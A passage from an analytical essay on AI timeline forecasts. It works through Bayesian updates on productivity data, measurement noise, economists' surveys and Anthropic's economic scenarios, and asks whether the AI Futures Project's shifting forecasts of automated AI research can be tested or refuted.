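| Short timeline, research first | 30% | 85% | 25.5% | 30.9% |
| Short timeline, economy first | 10% | 30% | 3.0% | 3.6% |
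| Long timeline | 60% | 90% | 54.0% | 65.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 82.5% | 100% |

Each product is the probability before multiplied by the chance of a small effect. The probability after is that product divided by the total of all the products, 82.5%.

In the third column, the research-first view gets 85% rather than 100% because AI companies sell their coding tools, which could have spread faster than most technologies do. The economy-first view gets as much as 30% because even smooth growth can start very low. In the forum post's model of tripling AI output, the economy can double within a year in 2032 even if AI has almost no effect in 2026. A long timeline gets 90% rather than 100% because AI could raise productivity a lot, as computers did in the late 1990s, while still being far from able to replace a researcher.

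Seeing a small effect lowers the probability of a short timeline from 40% to about 35%. Using odds gives the same result. The two short-timeline products sum to 28.5%, and dividing that by 40% gives a 71% average chance of a small effect under a short timeline. The chance without a short timeline is 90%, so the likelihood ratio is 71/90, or about 0.79. Multiplying the prior odds of 2 to 3 by 0.79 gives odds of about 0.53, which is a probability of about 35%.

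Almost all of the loss comes from the economy-first view, which drops from 10% to under 4%. The research-first view rises from 30% to 31%, but only because it gains some of the probability that the economy-first view lost. It becomes slightly less likely relative to a long timeline, because a small effect is less probable under the research-first view (85%) than under a long timeline (90%).

The 30% chance of small effects under the economy-first view has little influence on this result. Even if that view had ruled out small effects completely, the probability of short timelines would have fallen only to 32%, because the view accounted for only ten points of the original 40%. How the 40% was divided matters much more. Someone who gave 30% to the economy-first view and 10% to the research-first view, and agreed with everything else in the table, should fall from 40% to about 24%. Two people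 can therefore start with the same probability of short timelines, look at the same data and reasonably disagree about how much to update.

The probabilities in the second column also have to leave out the productivity data. If a reader is more skeptical because hospitals and law firms don't seem to be getting more done, putting that skepticism into the second column and then applying the third would count the same evidence twice.

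### What a boom would have meant

Suppose instead that AI had clearly been adding more than half a point a year by late 2026. Subtracting the table's figures from 100% gives this outcome a probability of 15% under research first, 70% under economy first and 10% under a long timeline. The probability of short timelines would then have risen from 40% to about 66%.

A forecaster's probability before seeing the data must equal the average of the probabilities they could end up with, weighted by how likely each is. In the example, the forecaster has a 17.5% chance of ending up at 66% and an 82.5% chance of ending up at 35%, which averages to 40%. If the average were different, the forecaster would already have a reason to change the 40%. So anyone who would have counted a boom as evidence for short timelines must count its absence as evidence against them, though only weak evidence, because a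 boom was unlikely anyway.

Critics of short timelines face the same constraint. Many ordinary technologies have raised productivity, and a critic might have dismissed an AI boom as another example. A critic who would have done so thinks a boom was about as likely under a long timeline as under a short one, and so can't treat the absence of a boom as evidence for a long timeline.

### The same figures at the end of 2029

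If effects are still small at the end of 2029, the odds shift much further. The illustrative chances of this are 10% under research first, 5% under economy first and 85% under a long timeline. Multiplying these by the prior probabilities gives 3%, 0.5% and 51%, so the probability of short timelines falls from 40% to about 6%. The likelihood ratio is roughly 0.1, compared with 0.79 in 2026, so a productivity figure that is weak evidence against short timelines in 2026 would be strong evidence in 2029.

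(This calculation starts from the original 40%, not from 35%. Effects that are still small in 2029 were almost certainly small in 2026 too, so applying both updates would count the early years twice.)

The change comes mostly from the research-first view, under which the probability of a small effect drops from 85% to 10%. Its supporters expect AI's economic effects to stay small only until AI automates AI research. In *AI 2027*, GDP is growing very fast by December 2027, so two more years of small effects would be very hard to reconcile with anything like that scenario.

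The 10% is too low for a forecaster who expects AI to match the best researchers only in late 2029, because the economy would have had no time to respond. With 40% instead, the probability of short timelines falls to about 20% rather than 6%. A small productivity effect therefore becomes strong evidence against a forecast roughly when the forecaster expects the economy to have reacted to automated research. For the AI Futures Project, whose members now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, that might be 2028 or 2029.

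### How much can noisy data show?

Productivity growth varies a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. US productivity fell by 1.6% in 2022 and rose by 3.0% in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This variation makes it hard to tell whether AI's effect is small, which the example has so far treated as known.

Suppose that yearly growth has a standard deviation of σ percentage points and that AI adds g points a year. Averaging over n years shrinks the noise to σ/√n, which is called the standard error. By a common convention, a gain stands out once it is twice the standard error. This happens when

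n = (2σ/g)²

With σ at 1.2 points, a gain of 0.3 points takes 64 years to detect, and a gain of 1 point takes about six.

The standard deviation of 1.2 points is close to the value computed from official data for ordinary years. Growth rates computed from the index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series for 1987 to 2024 have a standard deviation of about 1.45 points, or about 1.24 without the pandemic years 2020 to 2022.

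We can compare some estimates to see which gains economists could hope to detect. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 30 points in Epoch AI's GATE model. Syverson (2026) estimates that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two. He also calculates that US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s.

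| Gain in points a year | Where the figure comes from | Years to stand out if σ is 1.2 | Years if σ is 1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Acemoglu's forecast | about 1,200 | about 1,700 |
| 0.3 | A modest gain, for illustration | 64 | 93 |
| 0.7 | The pickup since mid-2022, whatever caused it | 12 | 17 |
| 1 | Past technology booms, low end | 6 | 8 |
| 1.5 | Past technology booms, high end | 3 | 4 |
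| 30 | GATE | under 1 | under 1 |

Even the pickup that started in 2022 would need about another eight years to stand out by this standard, and that still wouldn't show how much of it was due to AI. The 2.1% productivity growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported for the latest year is almost exactly the average for 1988 to 2024.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and most of them make detection look easier than it is:

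- We know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI. If we have to estimate that from past years, the estimate adds noise of its own. With fewer than 64 years of history and σ at 1.2, a gain of 0.3 points would never stand out, however long we waited.
- AI's gain arrives all at once and stays the same size. A real gain would probably start small.
- Each year's growth is independent of the last. In fact good and bad years come in runs. Growth was above 2.7% every year from 1998 to 2004 and below 1.5% every year from 2011 to 2018, so a few good years could easily be a run that has nothing to do with AI.
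- The figures are final. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) report that revisions published in 2021 still greatly changed estimates of trend productivity growth for 1999 and 2000.

The runs also help in one respect, because growth is steadier within a run. From 2011 to 2019 its standard deviation was only about 0.7 points. With that much variation, a gain of 1 point would stand out in two years and a gain of 0.3 points in about 21. This may be part of why economists have sometimes done better than the formula suggests. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) describes a statistical model for identifying switches between periods of high and low growth. The model detected the changes of 1997 and 2005 within about two years, and in early 2025 its estimated probability of a new high-growth period was 41%.

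Six years is therefore probably too pessimistic for a gain of a point or more. But even shifts that large have been hard to recognize as they happened. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) found that the shifts of the 1970s and 1990s were difficult to tell from passing fluctuations at the time, and that economists changed their long-run forecasts only gradually. *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (Abdelrahman and Foerster, 2026) finds no strong evidence of a new high-growth period in two well-known measures, but notes that the signals were also mixed early in the 1990s boom.

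Researchers can work around the small number of years of data by comparing industries, as Luck did for CSIS. Syverson found that productivity growth picked up more in the sectors that use AI most, but the relationship was too weak to rule out chance. It is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity accelerated despite little use of AI, though Syverson admits that dropping a sector because it doesn't fit the pattern is risky.

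### What noise does to the odds

Nobody has to wait for a gain to stand out before updating on it. Suppose one hypothesis implies an extra g points of growth a year, another implies none, and after n years average growth is exactly what it would have been without AI. If the noise follows a bell curve, the likelihood ratio is

exp(−n × g² / 2σ²)

With σ at 1.2 and a predicted gain of 1 point, the ratio is 0.71 after one year and 0.35 after three, which is already useful evidence. With a predicted gain of 0.3 points, the ratio is still 0.91 after three years, which hardly matters. The two-standard-error convention is a demanding test because it corresponds to a ratio of about 0.14.

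In the worked example, noise means we might think the effect is small when it's large, or the reverse. If economists misjudge it a quarter of the time, the chance that they report small effects is 67.5% under research first, 40% under economy first and 70% under a long timeline. The probability of short timelines then falls from 40% to about 37%, rather than to 35% as it would without noise. If economists were wrong half the time, their reports would be no better than a coin toss and shouldn't change the odds.

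The other problem is a bias that would not average out over time. Syverson describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity first falls short of true productivity and later overshoots it. To use a new technology well, firms have to retrain people and redesign how they work. When a company pays a team to reorganize it around AI, national accountants count the wages as a cost and usually record no output, whereas they would count an office built by the same team as output. Years later, the new organization helps produce goods and services but isn't counted as an input, so measured productivity is too high.

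In earlier work with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that the early stage could last well over a decade for other technologies, with a total error of more than 10%. He concludes that slow measured growth doesn't show that AI has no effect. This makes small *measured* effects more likely even if the economy-first view is right, which brings the likelihood ratio for 2026 closer to 1.

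But the J-curve can account for only a limited amount of missing growth. An error of 10% built up over ten years is about one percentage point a year, which could hide an ordinary technology boom but not an economy growing by 15% or 30% a year. The J-curve is therefore a decent reason not to read much into a small productivity effect in 2026, but it would be a poor reason for a forecaster of explosive growth to dismiss one in 2029.

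### What economists expect from very capable AI

The chances in the worked example are invented, but we can compare them with economists' forecasts. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with excellent track records and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. They described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked how the US economy would do under each.

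Their "rapid" level requires at least as much AI progress as a short timeline does. In it, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and automated researchers do years of work in months or days. The economists gave it a 14% chance on average. They might give it a higher chance now, since they answered before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, but their forecast of its effect on growth matters more here.

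| Economists' median forecast | All things considered | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| TFP growth a year, to 2030 | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| GDP growth a year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.5% |

The economists expect AI that outperforms people at most things to raise average growth by less than one percentage point in the 2020s. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, a gain of 0.8 points would take nine years to distinguish from normal variation.

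If the economists are right, the dated example was far too confident in lowering the probability of short timelines from 40% to 6%. Their pooled forecasts give an 80% range for growth in 2025–2029 of 1.2% to 6.4% with rapid progress and 0.7% to 4.6% overall. Bell curves fitted to those ranges imply that the chance of growth below 3% is about 35% with rapid progress and 59% overall. We can use the rapid-progress figure for short timelines. The overall figure is roughly right for long ones, because the economists thought rapid progress unlikely. Growth below 3% would then lower the probability of short timelines from 40% to 28%.

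A skeptical economist who expects 3.3% growth even with superhuman AI can't also treat 2.5% growth as strong evidence that superhuman AI is far away, because that forecast implies the economy would look much the same with or without such AI. Slow growth is better evidence against the prediction that powerful AI will transform the economy quickly.

Timing explains part of the economists' caution. The growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, while AI has until the end of 2030 to reach the rapid level, so most of the forecast period could pass before the most powerful systems arrive. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, economists also cite delays in adoption, such as the decades that electricity and personal computers took to raise productivity. They mention shortages of chips and energy, aging populations and trade wars as well.

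But timing can't be the main explanation, because they expect only 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, some fifteen years after AI has reached the rapid level. The AI experts' median for that period is 5.3%. Karger and colleagues found that people disagree about long-run growth and employment mainly because they disagree about what very capable AI would do to the economy, not about how fast AI will improve. In the worked example, this means that people disagree at least as much about the chances in the third column as about the probabilities in the second.

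### Anthropic's scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, gives more detail about when different futures might start to look different in the data. It attaches no probabilities to its three scenarios.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
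| Share of those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The third row is the product of the first two. All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI affected 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of those, or 1.4% of all work. If AI makes that work about a third more productive, and labor earns 60% of income, the gain is roughly 0.3% of GDP. Korinek and colleagues find that the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, and that nobody can rule out any of the three today.

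This supports a likelihood ratio close to 1 for 2026, though partly because the scenarios share a starting point and so can't differ much in that year. The starting point is still informative, because Korinek and colleagues estimated it from actual use of AI and found that even 15% growth by 2030 could begin from there.

By the end of the decade, the scenarios would be easy to tell apart by their growth rates. Growth of 5.4% would be faster than in any year of the dot-com boom and nearly three standard deviations above the model's 2% baseline without AI. Growth of 2.4% would take decades to distinguish from that baseline. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive guide to the scenarios, describes the modest case as hard to see in macroeconomic data.

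The substantial scenario is also closer to the economists' forecast than it looks. In it, GDP rises by about 22% between 2024 and 2030, an average of 3.3% a year, which matches the economists' median for rapid AI progress. But most of the scenario's extra growth comes at the end. The same average could come from five similar years, which would be hard to interpret, or from ordinary growth until 2027 followed by a year above 5%, which would be easy to notice. The economists forecast only the average, so the late 2020s could be more informative than the survey suggests.

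The scenarios are less useful for deciding whether AI research or the wider economy will change first. According to the guide, the extreme case would probably require AI that improves itself, which the model doesn't include. The model takes AI's abilities as given, and faster research adds less than 1% to productivity in every scenario. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, and several economists who reviewed the work thought it might understate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Some reviewers also considered the extreme scenario more of a thought experiment.

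GDP also can't separate what AI can do from how much people use it. In the modest scenario, AI does 4% of all work because it affects 20% of tasks and people use it for 20% of those. It would also do 4% if it affected 50% of tasks and people used it for 8% of those. An economy with very powerful AI and slow adoption could therefore look like the modest scenario for years, which is what the research-first view predicts until AI research is automated.

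Surveys and tests can measure the two separately, and sooner. In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities grow, how fast it spreads and how much it raises productivity where people use it. Axios adds that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs. Those shocks would affect GDP much more than they would affect a count of the tasks people do with AI. The paper's formulas imply that AI will do about 2% of all work at the end of 2027 in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7% in the extreme one, before most of the difference in GDP has appeared.

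## Does expecting no early signal protect the forecasts from refutation?

If small economic effects in 2026 hardly count against the research-first view, a critic could fairly ask what would. Its supporters can explain each year of small effects by saying that AI hasn't automated AI research yet. By the time GDP data could refute them, governments and companies will already have acted on the forecast or ignored it. And if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the forecasters can pick a later year, much as the followers of the American preacher William Miller picked a later date in 1844. He had told them to expect the Second Coming by March, and when it didn't happen they settled on October.

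The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because it predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and astronomers could have measured a different amount during the 1919 eclipse. Popper contrasted it with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could use feelings of inferiority to explain both why one man drowns a child and why another dies saving one.

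Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of Popper's, thought this was too strict, because scientists rarely drop a good theory at its first failure and are often right not to. He looked at what happens when scientists change a theory to deal with a failure. In the 1840s Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers saved the theory by supposing that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, worked out where it should be, and found Neptune there. When Mercury strayed too, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but never found it. Lakatos called a series of changes progressive if it leads to new predictions that succeed, and degenerating if it only rescues the theory.

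### Who expected a quiet economy, and when?

Kokotajlo's essay against using GDP dates from December 2020, about two years before ChatGPT. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gave AGI by 2030 a significant chance and wrote in the same article that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked this and other forecasts against events. The delay would look like Vulcan, the planet proposed to reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's theory, if the forecasters had first predicted a boom and added the delay only when none came.

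The forecasters don't deserve much credit for this prediction, though. Einstein's prediction was impressive because other physicists would have bet against it, whereas Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, including many who thought powerful AI was far away.

The charge does fit anyone who expected AI to be raising output by 2026 and adopted the research-first view only when it wasn't. Their prediction failed, and they should lower their probability of a short timeline before explaining why AI hasn't raised output.

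### What would prove the forecasts wrong?

A short timeline combined with the research-first view would be wrong if people were still doing most AI research well into the 2030s. It would also be wrong if AI took over the research and the economy then grew at its usual 2% or so for many years. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the forecast and think something like the second outcome is quite possible.

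How soon a delay would count as a failure depends on the forecaster. The forecasts are probabilities, so no outcome strictly refutes them. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat very improbable outcomes as refutations. Suppose we set the threshold at 10%. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published the dates by which each of them was 90% sure an Automated Coder (AC) would exist. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Brendan Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070. By this standard, if no AC has been built, Kokotajlo's forecast would be refuted in about three and a half years and Lifland's in about forty-four.

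Lifland's forecast can be tested, because we can also score forecasters against each other. In November 2026 the group gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028. Suppose a forecaster said 65% and a skeptic said 5%. If TED-AI doesn't arrive in time, the forecaster gave 35% to the actual outcome and the skeptic gave 95%, a ratio of 0.37. Someone who had trusted them equally should then think there is a 27% chance that the forecaster has the better model. If TED-AI does arrive in time, the ratio is 13 to 1 in the forecaster's favor. A single miss would therefore weaken the case for the forecaster's model without ruling it out, and a second miss of the same size would lower the 27% to about 12%.

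A harder problem is that outsiders may not be able to tell when AI has automated the research. The definition of a SAR depends on what a company would rather do without, and no company is likely to fire its researchers to find out. If growth stayed ordinary after 2028, a defender of the forecasts could say the SAR hadn't arrived, while a critic could say it had arrived but changed little. They would need to agree beforehand on how to recognize a SAR without looking at GDP.

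None of this answers the complaint that the test comes too late. Popper's demand has no deadline, so a forecast can satisfy it and still be useless to a government that has to decide in 2027. To be useful in time, a forecast needs intermediate predictions, and *AI 2027* has many. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes the effort put into "concrete, falsifiable predictions" and compares them with events. The AI Futures Project now counts some of the scenario's predictions as misses, including that China's government would consolidate the country's AI projects in mid-2026. It says its biggest error was its prediction about public attention to AI, because the survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase.

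For the quantitative predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. Their estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace in February 2026 and 70–90% by August. This is informative, but any shortfall can be interpreted as a delay. If data centers, coding scores and revenue all come in low, the result is a slower estimated pace, even though the scenario might instead be wrong about where things are heading. The scoring also leaves room for choice. In February, averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the less flattering 65%. In August they dropped some of the older predictions.

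### How the dates have moved

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times, and it has also changed the milestone it reports most prominently. The medians below come from its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from the August and November updates by Lifland and colleagues. A median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of happening. A dash means these sources don't state a median.

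| Forecast published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | — | 2030 | — |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 | — |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | AC | late 2029 | early 2032 | — |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 | — |
| April 2026 | AC | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | — |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | — |
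| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | SAR | about the end of 2028 | — | — |
| November 2026 | SAR | by the end of 2027 | by the end of 2027 | by the end of 2027 |

(The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are approximate because the update reported only that they had moved about a year and a half earlier.)

Only rows with the same milestone are comparable. Comparing Lifland's 2031 for TED-AI with the 2030 for an AC would suggest a small change, but Lifland's date for TED-AI had moved four years later and then earlier again. In early 2026, newspapers made a different mistake by comparing the most likely single year in *AI 2027*, 2027, with the new medians, which exaggerated how much later the group's forecasts had moved. The AI Futures Project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

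Still, in the nine months after April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by three and a half, or at least three months for every month that passed. By January 2026, these shifts were some evidence that the predicted date would keep receding indefinitely.

By November 2026 the group's estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 had returned to close to even, about what Kokotajlo's median had implied at the start. Over a longer period, most changes in the forecasts have been toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

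### A curve that reaches infinity

The most detailed criticism of the original timeline model came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. The model used METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the tasks, measured by how long they take a person, that AI completes at a given success rate. About 40% of the model's probability went to a curve on which the time horizon first doubled in 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings is then

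4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so on this curve AI can do tasks of any length by the end of 2028, however weak it is at the start. The model started from a time horizon of 15 minutes. Reaching tasks that take ten working years would need about 16 doublings, or 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, about sixty billion times shorter, would have taken 45 months, only eight months longer.

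The forecast can be refuted because the curve gives a definite deadline, but that deadline hardly depends on what AI can do now. titotal also objected that there was little evidence for this curve over others. Six curves arguably fitted METR's data, so by choosing among them, forecasters could put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the corrections and paid titotal a $500 bounty. They removed one argument for the curve, which titotal had shown to point the other way, and admitted that a graph they had posted did not represent the model well. But they still argued that doublings get easier, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks probably takes less new skill than going from one day to ten. They also thought a forecast had to include important factors even where data were lacking, and that nobody had published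 a better model.

At first the forecasters didn't expect the criticism to move their median much, but they later added that it plausibly would. In July 2025 Lifland moved his forecast for TED-AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model.

Personal judgment still affects the dates. In April 2026 Kokotajlo brought his date forward, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had seemed so impressive. He lowered the time horizon needed for an AC from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, which, at four months each, brings the date forward by about six months, more than a third of the whole move. In August the group found it encouraging that three methods gave similar dates for an AC, but its members had guessed the inputs to all three. They tried not to look at the results while guessing, but reported that Lifland had seen some of them first.

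### Learning or evasion?

A forecaster can honestly push back a predicted date without any new argument. Suppose AI has the same chance of arriving each month until it arrives, and a 50% chance of arriving within three years. If a year passes without it, the median is still three years away, so the predicted date has moved a year later. But the chance of arrival by the original date has fallen from 50% to 37%. An honest forecaster will report that drop, so tracking the probability of arrival by a fixed date is a better way to catch evasion than tracking the median. The AI Futures Project passes this check for 2025, because its medians moved later by more than the time that had passed, which implies a large loss of confidence in arrival by 2027.

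It does less well on Lakatos's question of whether the changes led to successful predictions, because one revision produced a new prediction that failed. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast for full coding automation to a later date, largely because it had come to expect less speed-up from AI before that point. Less than a year later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

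They said the model was wrong and published possible explanations. They also kept using it, after discarding the simulations that didn't match METR's estimate. The remaining simulations put the arrival of a SAR as early as February 2027. This is the correct way to update if the model is sound, but a result that had a 4% chance under the model is a good reason to think it isn't. Simpler extrapolations, which don't depend on the whole model, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

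Outsiders can't check all the evidence behind the November update. METR's public report leaves out the specific evidence that growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article on the former OpenAI researcher's change of mind.

The pattern of the moves suggests a different fault, slow adjustment to new evidence, though it could be chance. If forecasters took in all the evidence at once, nobody could guess which way they would move next. The group's dates moved later several times in a row in 2025 and then earlier three times in a row in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that people making big changes in November should have made many of them months before. Mowshowitz puts a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%, and would find it surprising but not shocking if, without a slowdown, nothing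 close to one existed by the end of 2028.

Adjusting slowly makes a forecaster less accurate, but it is a poor way to avoid being proved wrong. A group trying to protect a prediction of 2027 probably wouldn't have moved its forecast to the 2030s in late 2025, and then had to explain why it moved it earlier again.

### What if someone slows AI down?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted that it hadn't been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. Part of the August move to earlier dates could therefore come from the condition rather than from new evidence.

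Taken literally, the condition could excuse any failed forecast, because no company works as fast as is technically feasible. Money runs short, managers choose the wrong projects and lawyers object. The November wording is stricter because it assumes only "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so these ordinary delays would not excuse a failed forecast.

Anthropic soon slowed down deliberately. In September, its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI more slowly. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large amount of data.) Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic wanted time to improve security and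 alignment, that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Amodei was prepared to extend the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

The forecasters could have used the expected lack of an early signal to protect their forecasts from refutation. Instead, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that one of Anthropic's promises postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model behind this estimate slightly understates the effect. The delay is so short because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expects this wait to delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by about two weeks and top-expert-dominating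 AI (TED-AI) by about four, if it stays in force for the whole period in which AI takes over the research.

These estimates limit how much lateness the condition can excuse. Suppose there is no SAR at the end of 2027. Anthropic's pretraining delay would explain a few days of lateness, and the 14-day waits would explain about two weeks. Someone who distrusts the model could count all six weeks of the pretraining delay and add two for the waits, but that would extend the forecast only to late February 2028. A delay at Anthropic also doesn't explain why no other company had built a SAR. If there were still no SAR at the end of 2028, neither measure would be a serious excuse.

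A longer waiting period would excuse a longer delay. Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay a SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because researchers could keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures all depend on a model that has already been badly wrong once. But the forecasters have published them before the outcome is known, so they can't claim a much longer delay later without contradicting themselves.

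It may be hard to tell whether a slowdown is real. StanislavKrym (2026) shared the announcement in a forum post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pause would not excuse a missed forecast.

A real pause, by contrast, would leave the forecast untested. If governments stopped frontier AI research in the middle of 2027, nobody would find out whether a SAR would otherwise have arrived that year, and a bet on the forecast should be called off. Lifland and his colleagues want such a pause, so they are working to bring about a situation in which their forecast can't be proved wrong. A doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking also prevents her warning from being tested, and we don't usually think the warning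 was dishonest. But the group couldn't count a pause as evidence that it had been right. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, so at Anthropic, at least, small delays seem more likely than a full stop.

### Long timelines have an excuse too

People who expect powerful AI to take decades can protect their view in much the same way. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It reached 94% by September. After each result, a skeptic can answer that hospitals and law firms work much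 as they did before, and that new technology takes decades to spread.

No laboratory breakthrough can refute Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of diffusion, but for the same reason, the theory can't support a long timeline for automating AI research. Someone who uses it to explain away every new ability is no longer forecasting when AI will be able to do things, only when AI will affect the economy. Narayanan has at least said that recursive self-improvement would change his mind.

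A skeptic can also specify what progress a forecast requires before its deadline. A writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, did this for Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. He put the chance at about 6%, defined the prediction precisely enough that events could prove it false, and described the intermediate progress needed for it to come true. He also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions of its own. Such predictions can show either side that it is wrong before the deadline, without waiting for GDP to move.

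## Which observations can test the forecasts before the economy moves?

If AI is going to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, then in 2026 researchers at the leading AI companies should already be working faster because of it, the companies' models should be improving faster than before, and customers should be paying much more for them. The revenue figures are public, but only the companies can measure how much faster their researchers work, and even they are unsure.

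### How the scenario's early predictions did

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade the numerical predictions in *AI 2027* by pace. If the scenario predicted that a quantity would grow by a certain amount in six months and it took twelve, the pace is 50%. The overall pace was about 65% in February 2026 and 70–90% by August, but these figures average results that vary a lot. The table gives the individual results for 2025.

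| Indicator | What *AI 2027* predicted | What happened | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Yes |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI | Mostly, from company statements |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it by October | Yes |
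| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, but probably no training run much larger than GPT-4.5's | Partly; companies keep training runs secret |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Already noticeable in early 2025, then rising | Well below the prediction | Hardly |

A sixth indicator, METR's time horizon, was either on pace or well behind, depending on which forecast it is compared with. It moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasters' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error.

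At 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo pushed this back to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027.

An average like this is a weak test of the research-first view, because benchmark scores and data center growth could match the forecasts even if AI never learns to run a research program.

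### Which measure matters most?

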